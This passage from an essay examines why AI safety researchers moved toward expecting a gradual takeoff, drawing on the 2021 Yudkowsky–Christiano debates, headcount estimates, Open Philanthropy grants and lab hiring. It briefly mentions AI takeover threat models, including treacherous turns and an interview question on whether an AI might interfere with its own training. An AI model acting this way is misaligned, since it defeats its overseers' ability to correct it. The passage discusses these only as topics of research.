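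These statements show that some people moved in each direction and others kept their views. They cannot show how common each response was, because people who have just changed their minds have more reason to say so than people who have not. Around 2021, one LessWrong user had the impression that the gradual view had gone from a minority to a majority position on the forum, mainly because of Christiano, but did not know whether the same was true among alignment researchers.

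### Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2021

In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued at length about takeoff. On 14 September, at Ngo's request, Yudkowsky went through Christiano's 2018 post, commenting live, and the two then discussed it. Six days later they continued the discussion with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Christiano thought that Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had been. He asked Yudkowsky how he expected a graph of chess programs' strength over time to look, and whether neural networks would show up on it as a noticeable jump.

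According to MIRI's index of the conversations, the last exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano took place between 19 October and 27 November. Yudkowsky opened it by sharing a Twitter post that he called "an iota of evidence" for Christiano's side. Fifteen days later he brought up EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned to play Atari games unusually quickly. If the result was real, he wrote, it falsified Christiano's view as applied to some of the most important current AI research. He acknowledged new evidence for both sides, but the piece he considered strong supported what he already believed.

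Neither man gave up his position. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, a summary of the exchange, reports that they had trouble finding a specific point on which the whole disagreement depended, or predictions that would soon show who was right. In the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations AMA Discussion*, one of the people who had debated Yudkowsky concluded that further argument would probably run into the same underlying disagreement about how far to rely on very abstract theories. This person thought it would be more productive to try to think from within Yudkowsky's worldview until they could reach his conclusions themselves.

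Yudkowsky had already debated a similar question with Hanson on a blog in 2008. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected an AI revolution to unfold over decades, much as the Industrial Revolution did. Thirteen years later Yudkowsky still expected a sudden takeoff, although he had apparently changed his mind about how AI would be built. Two forum users who compared his writings agreed that he had once expected progress to depend more on deep insights into intelligence, and had later accepted that companies were making progress by building ever larger neural networks. One of them could find no place where he had revised his older account of takeoff to match.

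Yudkowsky and Christiano are poor guides to how often researchers in general changed their minds, because both had defended their views in public for years and had considered each other's arguments well before 2021. Their 2021 conversations show that two informed people can argue at length without reaching agreement, but not how many readers the arguments persuaded.

More recent statements suggest that some of the same people remain open to rapid change. In *What just happened?*, Ngo wrote that events had vindicated Christiano's case for a much slower takeoff than Yudkowsky originally predicted. But he also wrote that Christiano now took seriously an imminent "software-only singularity", an explosion in AI ability that needs no extra hardware. Ngo did not expect one himself, and he based his account of Christiano's view on talks and writing by Christiano that are not public. This view need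 not mean that Christiano changed his mind, since he had given a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance years earlier. In an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Cotra discussed plans to have AI systems work on safety during a "crunch time" when AI might be improving itself.

### Few major changes, or many small ones?

Daniel's impression in 2020 was that few people had changed their minds in major ways. He described disagreements that had lasted for years with little progress, and people who had mostly stopped talking to the other side. He had shared an office for months with colleagues whose views he thought were badly wrong, without ever discussing those views with them. Organisers had spent dozens of hours of people's time on conversation formats meant to help the two sides understand each other. Daniel thought these had largely failed, though other thoughtful people disagreed.

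The only major change he named was in Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who had come to take AI risk more seriously by September 2016. Daniel also recalled an influential researcher whose very short timelines had become even shorter between 2017 and 2018, though neither change was about takeoff.

Daniel's impression and the 69% could both be accurate. Clarke and colleagues counted any fall, while Daniel was looking for major changes. A researcher who went from 25% to 20% would be one of the 52 and would still, in Daniel's words, hold "roughly the same view". Daniel was also thinking of people who had a considered view in 2017, whereas the survey went back to each person's first year. Someone who gave up on the sudden scenario between 2014 and 2016 would therefore count as having lowered their estimate in the survey, but Daniel would not count them as having changed their mind.

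People may also have changed what they talked about more than what they believed. A newcomer who thought that more safety researchers now expected a slow takeoff listed three possible reasons for the field's changing arguments: early advocates had changed their minds, the old arguments had attracted new people who then disagreed with them and developed their own, or others had misread the early advocates, who had perhaps stressed some of their beliefs more than others. One reply favoured the last explanation, arguing that successes in narrow areas of AI had made it easier to imagine engineers building a dangerous system piece by piece, so people no longer needed to invoke self-improving AI to explain the danger. On this account, early advocates could mention rapid self-improvement less while still considering it just as likely as before.

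A newcomer can change their mind after joining, which combines turnover with persuasion. If *Superintelligence* drew someone into the field in 2015 and they later changed their mind about takeoff, a count of joiners would attribute their effect on the field's average view to turnover alone.

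## Growth in people and money, and what funders chose

The more newcomers there were relative to the people already in the field, the further they could have moved its average view. Nobody took a census, so the available figures are estimates. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that there were about 30 technical AI safety researchers in 2017 and 100 in 2022. Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) reports Todd's figures but puts the 2022 number at about 300, plus roughly 100 people in governance and other non-technical work.

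### Why the headcounts differ

Todd made a quick estimate by multiplying about ten groups by about ten researchers each. McAleese listed the organisations and estimated the number of full-time researchers at each from staff pages, conversations with employees, author lists in recent publications, and LinkedIn. His technical list totals 277 researchers, with a range of 99 to 558.

The ten largest groups on McAleese's list have 142 researchers in total. If these were the ten groups Todd had in mind, 42 of the extra 177 people come from higher estimates for the same groups. Another 55 come from eleven smaller groups. The remaining 80 belong to none of the listed organisations, and McAleese found them by going through recent authors on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research. They include independent researchers, students and participants in training programmes. Todd's figure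 is therefore closer to a count of established staff, while McAleese's includes many people who had only just started, which makes the field look newer as well as larger.

The count of non-technical researchers is less certain, because it is harder to tell who works on catastrophic risk. One reader objected that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington policy institute, did not focus on AI safety, and thought about 55 was more accurate than McAleese's original 93. McAleese revised several estimates, bringing the total to 86.

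Todd's two figures imply growth of about 27% a year, and McAleese's model gives 28% a year since 2000. McAleese assumed that each organisation grew steadily from zero researchers at its founding to its 2022 size, rather than using headcounts from earlier years, and then fitted a curve to the totals. The curve passes through about 200 in 2022, well below McAleese's count of nearly 300.

In 2025 McAleese published a revision with a simpler assumption, that each organisation had always had its current number of staff. This inflates the early years. A reader who had been around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI, against about 50 in the revised model. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high and gave the constant-staff assumption as the reason. His 2022 list of organisations and founding dates, which has slightly different staff numbers from his main count, shows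 how much the assumption matters:

| Assumption about each organisation | 2015 | 2017 | 2022 | Growth since 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It grew steadily from zero | 22 | 39 | 237 | 11-fold |
| It always had its 2022 staff | 45 | 110 | 237 | 5-fold |

The field grew several-fold under both assumptions, but the original researchers make up at most 9% of the 2022 field under the first and at most 19% under the second. That difference affects any limit on how much persuasion the shift required. Steady growth is the more believable assumption, and its figure for 2017 is fairly close to Todd's 30. But both estimates leave out organisations that had closed by 2022, and neither can represent one that shrank, as MIRI later did.

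Headcounts also measure positions, and different people can fill those positions from year to year. More than half of the 237 researchers worked at groups that began in 2018 or later, or posted on the Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018. Many of them must have been new to the field, but some, such as Christiano, had only changed employers. Counting everyone at a new organisation as a joiner would therefore overstate turnover.

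### Where the money went

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, ran a grant competition for AI safety research with $6 million available. Open Philanthropy was then part of the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, Open Philanthropy's Howie Lempel reviewed the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, one of its technical advisers and later a co-founder of Anthropic. They found that $6 million would leave several promising proposals unfunded, so Open Philanthropy planned to contribute.

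Open Philanthropy soon became the main funder. By one later tally, its spending on technical safety rose from about $1.2 million in 2015 to $6.6 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017, and peaked at $81.7 million in 2021. About 70% of the 2017 total was one grant to OpenAI, for which Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $10 million a year for three years. In return, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board to help oversee its safety and governance work. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, acknowledged that OpenAI was then working mostly on advancing AI research. The grant bought influence over a leading AI company, and only part of it can have paid for safety research.

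Grant records such as Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) and Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2017) give the amounts for other organisations. These are some of the main awards:

| Year | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI | $0.5 million for one year |
| 2016 | CHAI | $5.6 million |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| 2017 | FHI | $2.0 million |
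| 2017 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for work with CHAI | $0.4 million |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years |
| 2019 | MIRI | $2.65 million over two years |
| 2019 | CSET, for governance research | $55 million over five years |
| 2020 | MIRI | $7.7 million over two years |
| 2021–2022 | Redwood Research, a technical safety nonprofit | $20.1 million |

Open Philanthropy also paid for people to enter the field. From 2018, its AI Fellowship supported doctoral students in AI and machine learning. It separately gave MIRI $150,000 for stipends to programmers and other technical people who wanted to move into safety work.

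Between February and August 2022, the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave about $18.7 million to named AI safety recipients, or perhaps $32 million in all. Redwood alone received $6.6 million. FTX collapsed that November, which ended the grants and forced some recipients to return money. The fund may have drawn people into the field in 2022, but it came too late to cause a shift that Garfinkel and Daniel were already discussing in 2020.

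### The shrinking share of agent foundations

MIRI received about 10% of the money in the six grants listed for 2016 and 2017, or about 35% excluding OpenAI. These percentages only roughly indicate how much went to agent foundations. MIRI had announced a second research programme, on machine learning, in May 2016, and it planned to spend its first Open Philanthropy grant on both programmes (MIRI, 2016). The grants to FHI and CHAI were not all for machine learning.

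The change is easier to see in the number of researchers. On McAleese's 2022 list, MIRI had between a third and a half of technical researchers in 2015, depending on the assumption about growth, and 6% in 2022. The 2015 share is uncertain because MIRI, founded in 2000, moved to full-time technical research only in 2013, but the fall is too large for this to explain. MIRI's income rose substantially over the same period. In 2016 it was spending about $2 million a year. MIRI (2020) expected $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy alone over the next two years, roughly 60% of its budget.

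Agent foundations therefore became a smaller part of the field mainly because other kinds of research grew much faster. Even if MIRI's researchers had never changed their views, those views would still have become less common because so many people joined other parts of the field.

### What Open Philanthropy looked for

Funding can select for a view in two ways. Funders decide who is in the field by choosing projects they find credible, which lets some researchers stay and hire while others have to look for different work. Applicants also adapt to the funder. They may emphasise the parts of their research that it likes, change what they work on, or not apply at all. The same people may therefore stay in the field but describe their work differently, whether or not they have changed their minds.

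Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI is unusually good evidence of a funder's criteria, because the foundation published its reasons at length. The foundation asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, all on agent foundations. Four technical advisers (Christiano, Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Christopher Olah), seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed the papers. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

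Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research. The reviewed work seemed comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy also worried that MIRI's staff had very little practical experience of machine learning, and that its undiplomatic communication put off mainstream AI researchers. It considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 instead.

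MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they had too little time for discussion. Open Philanthropy saw no better way to judge. Karnofsky also acknowledged a risk in relying too much on a few advisers, because Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt were close friends and did not represent researchers in general.

These reasons show a clear preference about research methods but no comparable preference about takeoff. Open Philanthropy even counted MIRI's pessimism in its favour. MIRI assigned an unusually high probability to catastrophic accidents, and Open Philanthropy thought it valuable for some people in the field to concentrate on how standard approaches could go wrong. Christiano, the leading advocate of gradual takeoff, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI's work. We would expect him to have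 been among the least optimistic if disagreement about takeoff had decided the matter.

The next grant depended on credibility with machine-learning researchers too. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it had received a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before proving them. The reviewer was a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy's advisers remained sceptical on balance, but the review strengthened the case that MIRI's work had a small chance of being extremely valuable. Open Philanthropy now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget. A committee set the size of the later grants by combining its members' judgments, although Open Philanthropy's view of the basic arguments for and against had changed little.

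### Dewey's reservations

In 2017, Dewey gave his own view of MIRI's attempt to produce a complete and principled description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions. He thought that if this work matured and little other alignment research took place, it would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build safe advanced AI. He lowered the figure to about 10% after allowing for other research.

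He knew of no case where such a description had helped fix or prevent problems in a real AI system. Fewer AI researchers supported the work than he would have expected if it were very promising. He also thought, drawing heavily on Christiano's writing, that training AI systems to reason from human examples and feedback was a better approach. This approach fitted the methods AI researchers already used, and he thought a system trained this way would not need to understand human preferences perfectly to avoid disaster.

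Dewey openly wanted to influence who joined the field. He expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical safety funding to come from increasing the number of people who knew both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's research seemed much less useful for this because few AI researchers had shown interest in it. A funder with this goal would bring in people trained in machine learning even if it had no opinion about takeoff.

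One of Dewey's arguments comes close to the gradual view. He thought that if a lack of basic theory left researchers open to many unforeseen problems, some informative failures would probably appear in earlier systems, and researchers could then recognise the need for more theory. Someone who expected a sudden takeoff would have less reason to count on such warnings. But Dewey did not assume that every danger would appear early, and he mentioned treacherous turns as an exception. Soares replied that small mistakes early in a system's design could make it extremely hard to align, and that developers would struggle to put together a solution late in the process.

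Dewey gave substantial weight to the possibility that MIRI was right. He wanted to support enough of its research to find out whether it was more useful than it looked, and he thought MIRI's size at the time was about right for this. His reservations are therefore better evidence that Open Philanthropy was reluctant to expand work on agent foundations than that it wanted to drive that work out of the field.

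### The charge that funders favoured moderate views

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) accused Open Philanthropy of letting its beliefs about AI control its funding. He objected in particular to its beliefs that advanced AI was probably more than 30 years away and that the chance of its ruining everything was below 10%. He associated the first with Cotra's 2020 report on timelines and the second with a report by Joe Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy researcher, which put the risk at about 5%. He recalled staff telling him that these reports represented the foundation's view and that MIRI should address their premises if it wanted money.

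If Yudkowsky remembers correctly, this is direct evidence of pressure on an applicant to fit the funder's assumptions. Open Philanthropy had also written in 2016 that a renewal two years later would probably require a stronger case for MIRI's existing agenda, impressive results from its newer machine-learning agenda, or some other new benefit. That gave MIRI a reason to do more machine-learning work, but it cannot have been why MIRI started the new agenda, which it had announced before the first grant.

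Yudkowsky asked for evidence that people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of risk had controlled substantial funding before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Several replies described what people had believed. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, had run an exercise there in 2017 in which eight people plotted when they expected advanced AI. Five gave a median date of 2034 or earlier. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, had the impression that people close to Open Philanthropy generally expected advanced AI sooner than Cotra's report did. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had also worked at FHI, thought that Yudkowsky overstated the difference but was right about its direction. Cotton-Barratt had seen the reports as earnest attempts to find the truth and let others respond.

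Other people with apparent first-hand knowledge of Open Philanthropy disputed the link to its grants. One thought most staff working on AI grants had put the risk higher than Carlsmith did. Another believed the foundation had aimed most of its AI safety funding at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described, partly because staff thought they could do more good there. Bensinger's 2021 survey offers a little support. Four Open Philanthropy staff answered his question about AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, and put the risk at 50%, 50%, 35% and 6%. Four answers cannot represent the whole staff, and nothing shows which of the four made grants.

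The 2020 grant to MIRI is stronger evidence against the broadest form of the charge. Open Philanthropy supplied more than half the budget of an organisation whose leaders were among the most pessimistic in the field. Still, a committee outside the AI programme set the amount, and Yudkowsky could reply that a funder may support one dissenting organisation while favouring moderate views everywhere else. Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen, who led Open Philanthropy, claimed more broadly in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the foundation had deliberately funded many people who disagreed about the risks and how to reduce them. This is a funder's description of its own conduct, but the grants to MIRI are consistent with it.

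Applicants' beliefs about the funder may have mattered as much as its staff's private views. One participant recalled a confidential talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously, but worried that saying so publicly would draw others into building AI. Applicants who knew only the public reports could have toned down their views to suit a funder that was less moderate than it appeared.

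### Method and belief about takeoff

The dispute with Yudkowsky is about timelines and the probability of catastrophe, and a funder can hold moderate views on both while expecting a sudden takeoff. There is strong evidence that Open Philanthropy favoured machine-learning research over agent foundations, because it said so and gave its reasons. There is much weaker evidence that it favoured applicants who expected a gradual takeoff. It gave MIRI a total of about $14.6 million in general support. AI Impacts, whose founder had been one of the best-known critics of the sudden view, received $100,000 over two years in one Open Philanthropy grant, which MIRI passed on. The two organisations differed greatly in size and purpose, so the funding gap doesn't show that Open Philanthropy preferred applicants who expected a sudden takeoff either.

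A funder's preference about methods can change the balance of beliefs among the researchers it funds. Suppose 50 machine-learning researchers and 50 agent-foundations researchers apply for grants, and 70% of the first group expect a gradual takeoff but only 30% of the second. Half of all applicants then expect a gradual takeoff. A funder who never asks about takeoff gives grants to 40 of the machine-learning researchers and 10 of the others, choosing at random within each group. On average, 31 of the 50 recipients, or 62%, will expect a gradual takeoff.

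The size of this effect depends on how strongly people's methods correlated with their beliefs, which nobody measured at the time. Testing whether funders separately favored people who expected a gradual takeoff would require comparing applicants who proposed similar research but disagreed about takeoff. Published grant records list the successful applicants and seldom mention their views on takeoff.

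## Whom the labs and university groups hired

A popular explanation of the shift is based on a link between research methods and beliefs about takeoff. According to this explanation, AI companies and universities hired people whose training in machine learning had taught them to expect steady progress. Shah's 2020 correction about several researchers' backgrounds already weakened this account. A wider test is to look at whom the main employers wanted, what their recruits had studied, and what those recruits believed about takeoff before they arrived.

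### Four employers

OpenAI's safety team developed under Amodei, who joined in 2016. By 2020 Christiano was leading a team of seven there that worked on aligning GPT-3. His job notice, *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3* (2020), offered one or two places. It described a background in machine learning as "very helpful" but also invited applications from strong engineers who wanted to learn, and it included no question about applicants' views on takeoff. Recruits would write code for training large language models, run experiments and manage the work of about 70 people who supplied human feedback.

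Such a small round of hiring could not have changed the field's average view much by itself. If half of a field of 100 researchers expected a gradual takeoff, hiring two more who agreed with them would raise the share to only 51%.

CHAI opened in 2016. Shah and Gleave both joined it from other parts of computer science, so if machine learning shaped their views on takeoff, it probably did so after they had chosen to work on safety.

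Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave talks about the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, before starting the company. According to Ngo's 2026 account, *What just happened?*, Legg had only recently founded the technical AGI safety team when Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018. The team took AGI much more seriously than most of the company did, which made recruiting difficult, and it mainly hired people without traditional machine-learning backgrounds.

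Ngo worked on the team, but he gives no numbers, and "traditional" could mean several things. Wiblin, introducing him in an interview, said that Ngo had studied computer science and philosophy at Oxford and taken a master's degree in machine learning at Cambridge before joining the team as a research engineer. If Ngo meant a doctorate in machine learning, many of his colleagues could still have had some training in the field.

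By May 2022, DeepMind had two safety teams to recruit for. The Alignment Team ran many small projects, and the Scalable Alignment Team tried to make the most promising methods work on the largest models. *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams* (2022) asked for different skills in each role:

| Role | What the notice asked for |
|---|---|
| Research scientist, machine learning | A doctorate or comparable research skill; experience with language models useful but optional |
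| Research scientist, cognitive science | A research record in cognitive science; no machine learning needed |
| Research engineer | Roughly, the ability to reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours |
| Software engineer | Experience with fast code and large shared codebases; no machine learning needed |

The first paper from Anthropic, founded in 2021, described training a conversational assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. The work required people who could build and run large language models, as some of the founders had done at OpenAI.

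The labs wanted machine-learning skills, especially for engineering, but many known recruits had trained in something else. It is also doubtful that experience in machine learning leads people to the gradual view. Ngo recalls that DeepMind's most senior researchers had strong opinions about which new algorithms and insights would drive progress, and paid relatively little attention to OpenAI's first two GPT models, which owed more to engineering. A researcher who expects progress to depend on new insights has some reason to expect jumps, although the insights could also arrive in small steps.

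### Three ways a lab could come to favour the gradual view

Suppose most of a lab's safety researchers expect a gradual takeoff. The lab may have selected people who already held that view. People who held it may have preferred to work there, which would be self-selection. Or they may have arrived with a typical mix of views and adopted the gradual one from their colleagues or through their work. Each explanation, if it operated alone, would leave a different pattern:

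| Comparison | The lab selects for the view | Researchers select the lab | Employees adopt the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants and the rest of the field | Same mix of views | Applicants more gradualist | Same mix of views |
| Successful and rejected applicants | Successful ones more gradualist | Same mix of views | Same mix of views |
| Employees on arrival and years later | No change | No change | More gradualist later |

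A biography can sometimes show whether a person already held the view when they took the job or adopted it later, but not whether the employer chose them for that view or they chose the employer because of it. Determining that would require knowing what the rejected applicants believed.

Christiano is the best-documented case. He had been active on LessWrong since 2010, was doing significant alignment research by 2013 and wrote several papers on agent foundations. In 2017, after finishing a doctorate in learning theory, the mathematical study of how machines learn, he went to OpenAI (Filan 2021). Some forum readers knew his basic view, that takeoff would be gradual, before his 2018 post, and Daniel remembered his general outlook circulating by mid-2016. He probably held this view when he joined OpenAI, but he was already in the field, so his move did not add a gradualist to it.

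Shah already expected a gradual takeoff in August 2019, when he was at CHAI and had not yet joined DeepMind, so he did not adopt the view at DeepMind. He might have adopted it at CHAI. In a more recent interview with Wiblin, he still expected years, not months, to pass between the first automated AI researchers and a full explosion in AI ability, because these systems would be expensive and inefficient at first.

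The records of other prominent recruits are less useful. Ngo's biography shows what he had studied by 2018 but not what he then believed about takeoff. Amodei discussed AI risk with Yudkowsky in 2014, two years before joining OpenAI, but Ngo describes him as still new to the field around the time the company began and says he published little about his views. Two well-documented cases are too few to show which explanation was most common, especially because both men are known partly for defending the gradual view.

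### What the job notices selected for

The notices give some evidence of how employers selected applicants. DeepMind wanted applicants to understand the basic case for working on alignment and to reason about AI systems that did not yet exist. It did not expect them to have read hundreds of papers and blog posts. An interviewer might ask whether an AI system that learned about its own training would interfere with that training, but DeepMind said in the notice that this question had no correct answer. In the comments on *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*, Shah said that one interview stage was the same across the company.

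DeepMind probably did not formally screen candidates for their views on takeoff. The notice described the Alignment Team as a group of people with very different research agendas and perspectives, whom one would not normally expect to work together. Interviewers may still have preferred candidates who thought as they did.

Self-selection is easier to see in Christiano's notice. He argued that GPT-3 was similar enough to "prosaic" AGI for researchers to work on key alignment problems without relying on speculation. By prosaic AGI, he meant AGI that people could build without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. Someone who expected a new insight to produce a sudden jump would have less reason to think that lessons from GPT-3 would still hold afterwards, and might never have applied, even though nobody at OpenAI would have asked about takeoff.

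Christiano acknowledged this disagreement in the comments. Yudkowsky had called one of the team's results directly relevant to alignment but, in Christiano's words, still considered the team "pretty doomed". Christiano hoped that either his team would convince MIRI that aligning prosaic AGI was plausible, or MIRI would convince his team that it was not.

Fear of a sudden takeoff gave some people a reason to join a lab. If researchers find a powerful new method after years of slow progress, they may be able to immediately apply a large stock of unused computing power, called an overhang. Some safety researchers therefore argued for advancing AI sooner, so that later progress would be slower and less abrupt. Christiano used this argument to defend training language models on human feedback. He thought that avoiding the method would lead people to underestimate AI for longer, and that progress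 would then come faster once they realised their mistake. A researcher who accepted this argument could work at OpenAI and still think a sudden takeoff quite likely if labs held back, so a person's employer is an unreliable guide to their view on takeoff.

### Changing views after arrival

The 2022 notice encouraged people on DeepMind's Alignment Team to talk to colleagues who disagreed with them and to try to reach agreement, or at least understand the other position better. But newcomers had no single view to absorb. Ngo told the podcast host Steve Hsu that DeepMind before 2020 felt quite academic, with many competing research directions and many people who might otherwise have been professors.

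Some people also kept their views when most of their colleagues disagreed. In 2019 Jan Leike, then on DeepMind's safety team, argued in a presentation to colleagues that AGI was about six years away. Ngo had the impression that almost no one else at the company except Legg was sympathetic. Leike moved to OpenAI in 2021. If he left partly because more people there shared his outlook, this was self-selection, but Ngo does not give Leike's reasons, and the disagreement was about timelines.

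Public statements can also make people appear to have adopted a view when they have only become more careful. A commenter on Ngo's post, who had worked in communications and policy at DeepMind since 2018, said the company strictly controlled what staff said to outsiders. Researchers were told to answer questions about existential risk by dismissing "alarmism", comparing the fears to science fiction and turning to the benefits of AI. It took months of internal campaigning to change this. The commenter blamed middle managers who did not understand the technical issues, rather than DeepMind's leaders. If the account is accurate, a researcher who had warned about a sudden takeoff before joining could have stopped doing so without changing their mind.

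Hiring gradualists from outside the field counts as turnover, and a researcher already in the field changing their view on the job counts as persuasion. But when a lab hires a gradualist from elsewhere in the field, the field's average view stays the same. If 20 gradualists moved from other safety organisations to the labs, the labs would look more gradualist and the other organisations less so.

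### The departures from OpenAI

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues to start a project that they expected to focus less on products and more on research. Both sides described the split as friendly. Amodei told staff that he and OpenAI shared the goal of safe AGI that benefits humanity, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he looked forward to working with the new group. The project became Anthropic.

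For anyone counting views on takeoff, people who had worked on safety at OpenAI and continued at Anthropic were stayers, because they had moved within the field. Someone who had worked only on making AI more capable and took up safety at Anthropic would be a joiner because of the new work, not the new employer. Christiano, another stayer, left OpenAI soon afterwards and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit for theoretical research. ARC had two researchers, Christiano and Mark Xu, when its post *ARC is hiring!* advertised one or two more places for early 2022.

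Moves like these can make a view more influential without changing how many people hold it, because founders choose what a new organisation studies, whom it hires and what it publishes. In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, 50 expect a gradual takeoff. Five of those 50 leave a large company and start their own, and each now has five times the influence of an ordinary researcher. Researchers who expect a gradual takeoff are still 50% of the field, but their share weighted by influence rises to 58%. Later recruits might then adopt the founders' views, so turnover and perhaps persuasion would add to the original effect.

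Geoffrey Irving moved in the other direction, from OpenAI to DeepMind, already convinced that language models were a promising route to advanced AI. According to Ngo, who draws on Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, Irving's arrival redirected DeepMind's research by prompting its first serious push to build them. In 2020 he and his colleague Jack Rae started work on Gopher, the company's first large language model.

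It is less clear that Anthropic's founding made the gradual view more influential, because that depends on what its founders believed. Ngo quotes Amodei's explanation, from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, that OpenAI looked for systems short of AGI that posed some of the same difficulties, hoping that handling them well would prepare it for "the bigger leagues". This fits the gradual view, in which weaker systems give people useful practice. But someone unsure about takeoff could also want the practice, so the remark is weak evidence of how likely Amodei thought a sudden jump was.

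Commenters on Ngo's post disagreed about how much influence a job at a lab brings. One thought that early lab employees got much more respect than MIRI's staff, and cited a YouTube search that found many talks and podcasts by Ngo but only a couple of presentations by Scott Garrabrant, a leading researcher in agent foundations. Oliver Habryka, who organises private events for people in the field, replied that a lab job badly hurt a person's reputation in his own circle, where Garrabrant was highly respected. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares attracted plenty of attention without having worked at a lab. These are impressions from 2026, and a lab job may have had a different status in 2020.

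### Ngo's testimony and the replies

Ngo worked at DeepMind until 2020 and joined OpenAI in 2021. He writes that prestige was a large part of why he joined, though he expects it mattered less to most people who had joined before him. Once there, he found himself "flinching away" from doubts about powerful people. Altman argued that faster progress in algorithms would reduce a future overhang of computing power. Ngo took this argument at face value until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power.

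In a reply to a commenter, Ngo wrote that people take a prestigious, well-paid job and then tend to do what their colleagues approve of. He recalled that John Schulman, a researcher at OpenAI, had presented WebGPT, a language model that could browse the internet, as an alignment project because looking things up might make a model more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined it. If colleagues can influence what people count as safety research, they may also influence beliefs about takeoff, but Ngo gave no example of someone at a lab changing their view of takeoff for this reason.

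Ngo openly criticizes the labs and wants readers to reconsider whom they work for, fund and associate with. His account of his own motives deserves more weight than his inferences about other people's. For example, he accused Amodei of being unwilling to hold back a paper on how language models improve with scale, then withdrew the claim after commenters pointed to evidence that the paper had stayed unpublished for about six months. He explained that he had inferred the claim from Amodei's leading role in the work.

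Others in the field share parts of his criticism. Some interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* said the field had made mistakes by supporting the leading AI companies, which fed a race between them, and by doing too little independent thinking. The sample included no one from MIRI, so these complaints did not come only from the labs' best-known critics.

Several people at the labs rejected Ngo's account or said it did not fit them. A researcher who had been on OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team agreed with much of his history, but recalled telling the people involved at the time that the safety case for WebGPT was weak. Another commenter noted that Christiano and Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, both left OpenAI for a small organisation doing alignment theory, which is surprising if researchers stayed on such projects because the work seemed important. Ngo replied that the benefits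 of working at an AI company diminish after a few years, so some departures were consistent with his view.

The most detailed defence came from Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI systems whose work is hard for people to check. He argued that researchers cannot study alignment properly if they avoid every question that also bears on making AI more capable, and that they should understand simple methods before complicated ones. He accepted that alignment work had made AI more profitable and so sped up its development, but thought Ngo had merely assumed that the safety benefits were close to zero. Marks found Anthropic's leaders generally responsive to good arguments, and added that if they had fooled him, they would probably fool others.

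Shah has made a broader case for working at a lab, telling Wiblin that company safety teams were "probably the biggest force" making AI systems safer at a technical level. In the interview transcript, *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, he explains that his team usually plans between three months and five years ahead and does not try to solve every future problem in advance. This approach suits a gradual takeoff, which Shah already expected before he joined DeepMind, so the fit between his job and his belief is not evidence that he adopted the belief there.

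The defenders have an interest too, since they are judging work they have spent years on. But on takeoff, Ngo does not blame prestige or pressure from colleagues. He criticises Christiano for joining OpenAI and for never criticising it publicly while he was there, yet he describes Christiano's public writing as the main intellectual argument that changed the alignment community's outlook. He acknowledges that other people influenced the change less visibly. Because Ngo readily suspects self-interest, his account is modest evidence that persuasion played a real part.

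## Whom the training programmes admitted and what they taught

Ngo also chose much of what newcomers to the field read. Filan (2022) introduces him in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* as the designer of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online reading course that offered about 520 places in 2021 and 2022. A programme like this can attract people whose views already differ from the field's, and can also change their views. Both effects would appear as turnover in a count of joiners.

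### MIRI's workshops and summer programme

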